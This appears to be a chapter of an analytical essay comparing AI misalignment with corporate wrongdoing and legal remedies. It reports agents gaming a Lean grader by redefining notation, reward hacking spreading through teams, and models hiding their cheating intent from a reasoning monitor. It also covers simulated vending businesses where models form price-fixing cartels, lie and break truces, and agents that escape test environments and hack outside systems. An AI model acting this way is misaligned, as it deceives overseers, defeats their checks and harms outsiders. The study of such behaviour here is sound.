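Shen and colleagues' experiments showed that a team of AI agents could sideline members who raised ethical concerns. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents a set of mathematics problems and told them not to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent got round the automatic grader. The grader's filter blocked four commands in Lean, the language the agents wrote their proofs in, but it did not block local notation. The agent used local notation to redefine a theorem's symbols, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true while the theorem's text looked unchanged.

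The platform automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the trick while looking for good techniques. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly before they "solved" the remaining 34 in 27 minutes.

This is a small-scale example of a nearest unblocked strategy, since the filter listed four forbidden commands and the agent used something that wasn't on the list. The result supports the loophole claim. It also slightly supports the extremity claim, because the group pushed its score to the maximum, but only on one task, and most agents took no part.

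About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers. They audited fake proofs, warned others, filed complaints and proposed better checks, but the platform gave them no way to enforce anything. Like human whistleblowers, they needed someone outside the group who could act on a complaint.

Developers could provide that, but they may not want AI systems that report on the people who use them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) lists coaching whistleblowers as an alignment failure, alongside assisting fraud and sabotaging code. A company has good reason to fear an AI that accuses it because of a misunderstanding. But if an AI never reports its operator to a higher authority, dishonest operators escape a restraint that human staff sometimes provide.

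In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, so an honest agent could either submit it and fail or report the fault. The only way to pass was to write code that the instructions forbade.

Many of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any colleague's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents cheated. The agents had received a rule and a conflicting objective, much like the Soviet whaling captains who were ordered both to obey the convention and to fulfil the plan.

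After a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a far better detection rate than the one in three for corporate fraud. Yet 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated after seeing a cheat that was nearly always marked as rejected. Agents lost very little when their code was rejected, and their teammates could still learn from it how to cheat.

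Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When nobody objected, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to two after a second warning. But if the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. After three rounds, 30% of agents were cheating, or 12% if the honest agents posted warnings. The cheating did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Within a single conversation, however, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

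These results support only the loophole claim. The agents took a forbidden shortcut past one faulty test, and the experiments gave them little opportunity to do anything more extreme.

The results also varied greatly by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Three OpenAI models were much less reliable, and a single accepted cheat in the record was enough to make most of their agents cheat. The table shows the share of agents that cheated for each number of accepted cheats in the record.

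| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude's record is encouraging for efforts to train AI employees to be honest. But companies can also buy the other models, and models from the same developer may behave differently. In a 2026 study that Vaid cites, Hu and colleagues found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheating far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

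### Rivals and reaction time

Rivals of similar strength could restrain an AI system even if its own colleagues did not. LeCun's idea of a second machine that neutralizes a dangerous one depends on this. Some evidence on how AI rivals behave comes from Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model spends a simulated year managing stock and prices and dealing with suppliers, some of them dishonest. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

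Competition failed to keep prices down in a simulation that Futurism reported on in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later.

Later models did not get steadily better or worse. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, which Andon Labs published in May, reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and no longer lied about refunds or used its supplies to dictate a rival's prices. It also earned less. In June, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. But the news tracker Distill Intelligence noted that Fable 5 underperformed too, so these results don't show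 that dishonesty raises profits, even in the simulation.

Claude Opus 5 followed in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers and paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across six runs. It recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed that the competitors split the products between them or agree on minimum prices. Such agreements differ little from price-fixing and are also generally illegal.

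Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its rivals, while an OpenAI model broke two and the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke one. TechFeed reported that Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week. This was dishonest, but customers usually benefit when a price-fixing agreement collapses, and models that kept their promises to each other would form more dangerous cartels.

A human business owner would recognize every one of these tricks. They show that models told to make money will exploit gaps in the rules and sometimes break the law, but they don't support the extremity claim, because a bottled-water cartel is nothing like the solutions Yudkowsky describes. The models may also have realized that the business was not real. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs doubts that this is reassuring, because nobody has established that models distinguish simulations from reality as reliably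 as people distinguish video games from life.

Early AI agents running real shops were too incompetent to be ruthless. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines, which had taken in more than $14,000 from over 500 users. In Project Vend, an experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost money. Like the small electricity generators in Texas, these agents failed to maximise profit because they lacked skill, so their harmlessness is weak evidence of how more skilful successors would behave.

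Speed may matter as much as skill, because bans work only if the government can keep up with each new substitute. The DeepMind agents spread a new trick through their whole project in less than half an hour, and no legislature can amend a law that quickly. But an automated overseer could react just as fast, and AI is easier to withdraw than a company's staff. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can remove it everywhere at once, although it can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

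### Filling the gaps in an objective

Besides punishing companies, courts decide what a contract requires in situations it doesn't cover. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's objective to a contract with gaps. Contracts have gaps because the parties can't foresee everything, covering every possibility would cost too much, and some facts can't be proved in court. Designers leave gaps in an AI's objective for similar reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard a flawed objective as normal rather than accidental.

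"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" discusses a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, somebody puts a vase in its path. The robot's objective rewards moving boxes and leaves out vases, so it knocks the vase over. A worker paid by the box would walk round it. Their contract doesn't mention vases either, but law and custom have in effect added a term to it. A court might make the worker pay for the damage, the employer might fire them, and they would probably feel ashamed.

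The designers can't solve the problem by telling the robot to disturb as little as possible. If the boxes contain equipment for treating injured people, saving time may matter more than saving the vase, but perhaps not if the vase is sacred to the patients. The worker can use local custom to judge what others would consider reasonable, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need some way of doing the same.

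Progress in language models since 2018 has made part of this much easier. A current model can explain why a mover should avoid the vase and when an exception would be reasonable. But the worker also has something to lose by ignoring the custom, while an AI that knows the custom may have no reason to follow it. Vaid's agents had instructions not to cheat, and many cheated anyway.

Developers can try to supply the missing motive through training, and this is the optimists' main argument. They can train a model to give weight to honesty or other people's interests, then copy the improved model as often as they like.

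Developers have also moved away from lists of bans. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains why the models should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and care. OpenAI reasoned that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

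In Kaplow's terms, these documents consist largely of standards, which may suit AI better than they suit people. A model can work out what "reasonable" means in seconds, while the same work is slow and expensive for a company with lawyers. But the model's compliance still has to be judged, and in training the judge may be a hurried person or another model. If the judge makes predictable mistakes, a capable system can learn to win the judge's approval without meeting the standard.

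AI systems can also be tested far more thoroughly than companies. No regulator could put Volkswagen's managers through the same decision a thousand times and change one fact each time. Vaid did nearly that with AI agents and found that a single sentence about acceptance had a large effect on cheating. A developer can delete such a sentence the same day, but there is no comparable way to remove a bad habit from a company.

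These advantages are real, but tests do not always agree. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published its account of the broken truces. Both findings may be correct, because the model could behave well in Anthropic's tests and badly when it had to compete for money.

Direct training can also fail in a way that resembles the nearest unblocked strategy problem. In a 2025 experiment that Vaid describes, Baker and colleagues used a monitor that read a model's written reasoning to catch cheating. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, which penalized visible plans to cheat. Under strong optimization, models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

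Economists suggest a remedy for part of this problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the argument that schools may do better paying teachers a fixed salary than rewarding high test scores, because strong rewards for what is easy to measure draw effort away from everything else. The Chicago results support that advice. For AI, it would mean weakening the rewards for passing automatic tests, even if performance suffers somewhat. A developer racing against competitors may be reluctant to accept that.

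Work on renegotiation raises a further doubt about LeCun's hope that engineers can keep editing a machine's objective. A contractor with a signed agreement can demand payment before accepting new terms. An AI able to resist changes to its objective would have similar bargaining power, so editing is most dependable before a system gains that ability. Current models seem well short of it, which is a good reason to find and correct their faults now.

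### Obeying the law and paying for breaking it

In a 2025 Fordham Law Review article, Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed a more specific aim for training. They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break the law, even when breaking it would help the people the agents work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal starts from the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. Agency law assumes that such people remain responsible for obeying the law themselves. Otherwise, employers could profit from crimes by having somebody else commit them.

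Law-following agents could fill the role of the employee who refuses to take part in wrongdoing. They would refuse to falsify accounts for a dishonest executive or to help a president seize power illegally. They might do this more reliably than people, since most of the named employees who exposed corporate frauds lost their jobs or responsibilities, and an AI has no career to protect. Because such agents would refuse illegal orders, this proposal also answers part of Kulveit and colleagues' worry about automated armies and bureaucracies.

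Obeying the law restrains an AI system only as well as the law itself does. An agent that followed every statute could still have invented the single malt, and Leopold's decrees permitted much of what his companies did. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that lawmakers had human abilities in mind. Some acts are harmless when a person does them but would do damage at the speed and scale of AI. For instance, large numbers of sophisticated agents might learn to evade safeguards against market manipulation that regulators designed for human traders. Many offences also depend on what the accused intended, and courts can't easily apply that test to software.

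Someone must also be held liable when agents break the law. The threat of prison doesn't deter a program, and a single model may be running as thousands of copies, so it isn't obvious which one to hold responsible. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes to assign liability through corporation-like entities called A-corps. It responds to the fear that A-corps would hasten human disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That argument assumes votes will still influence governments when they no longer need their voters, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

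For now, the companies that build and run AI systems are the obvious targets for legal action. An early test came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no current evidence that any of the agents tried to report or stop what the others were doing. The break-in is more relevant to the extremity claim than the vending tests are, because the agents went well outside their assigned task and attacked an outsider. It still fell far short of the irreversible harm in the catastrophe claim.

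California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The word "foreseeable" may be important because the state can argue that OpenAI was at fault without showing that anyone there wanted the attack. If courts accept the argument, developers will have more reason to look for dangerous behaviour before it does harm, but if courts excuse whatever a developer did not know about, some developers may prefer not to look.

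It is also uncertain whether European law covers tests of AI systems. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose AI up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. But some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption applies to such tests, according to The Next Web, which would leave the law not covering the stage at which developers first discover what a new system will do.

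Even a court that applied the law perfectly could not make a developer pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing a disaster that would cost the world $50 trillion, and could remove the risk by spending $10 billion. The expected harm is $500 billion, far more than the precaution would cost. But the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion, and it saves money by taking the risk. Innospec's judges faced a smaller version of this problem when the company could not afford the fine it deserved. Governments can reduce the problem by requiring safeguards before a system runs, though they would then have to write requirements that developers can't satisfy merely on paper.
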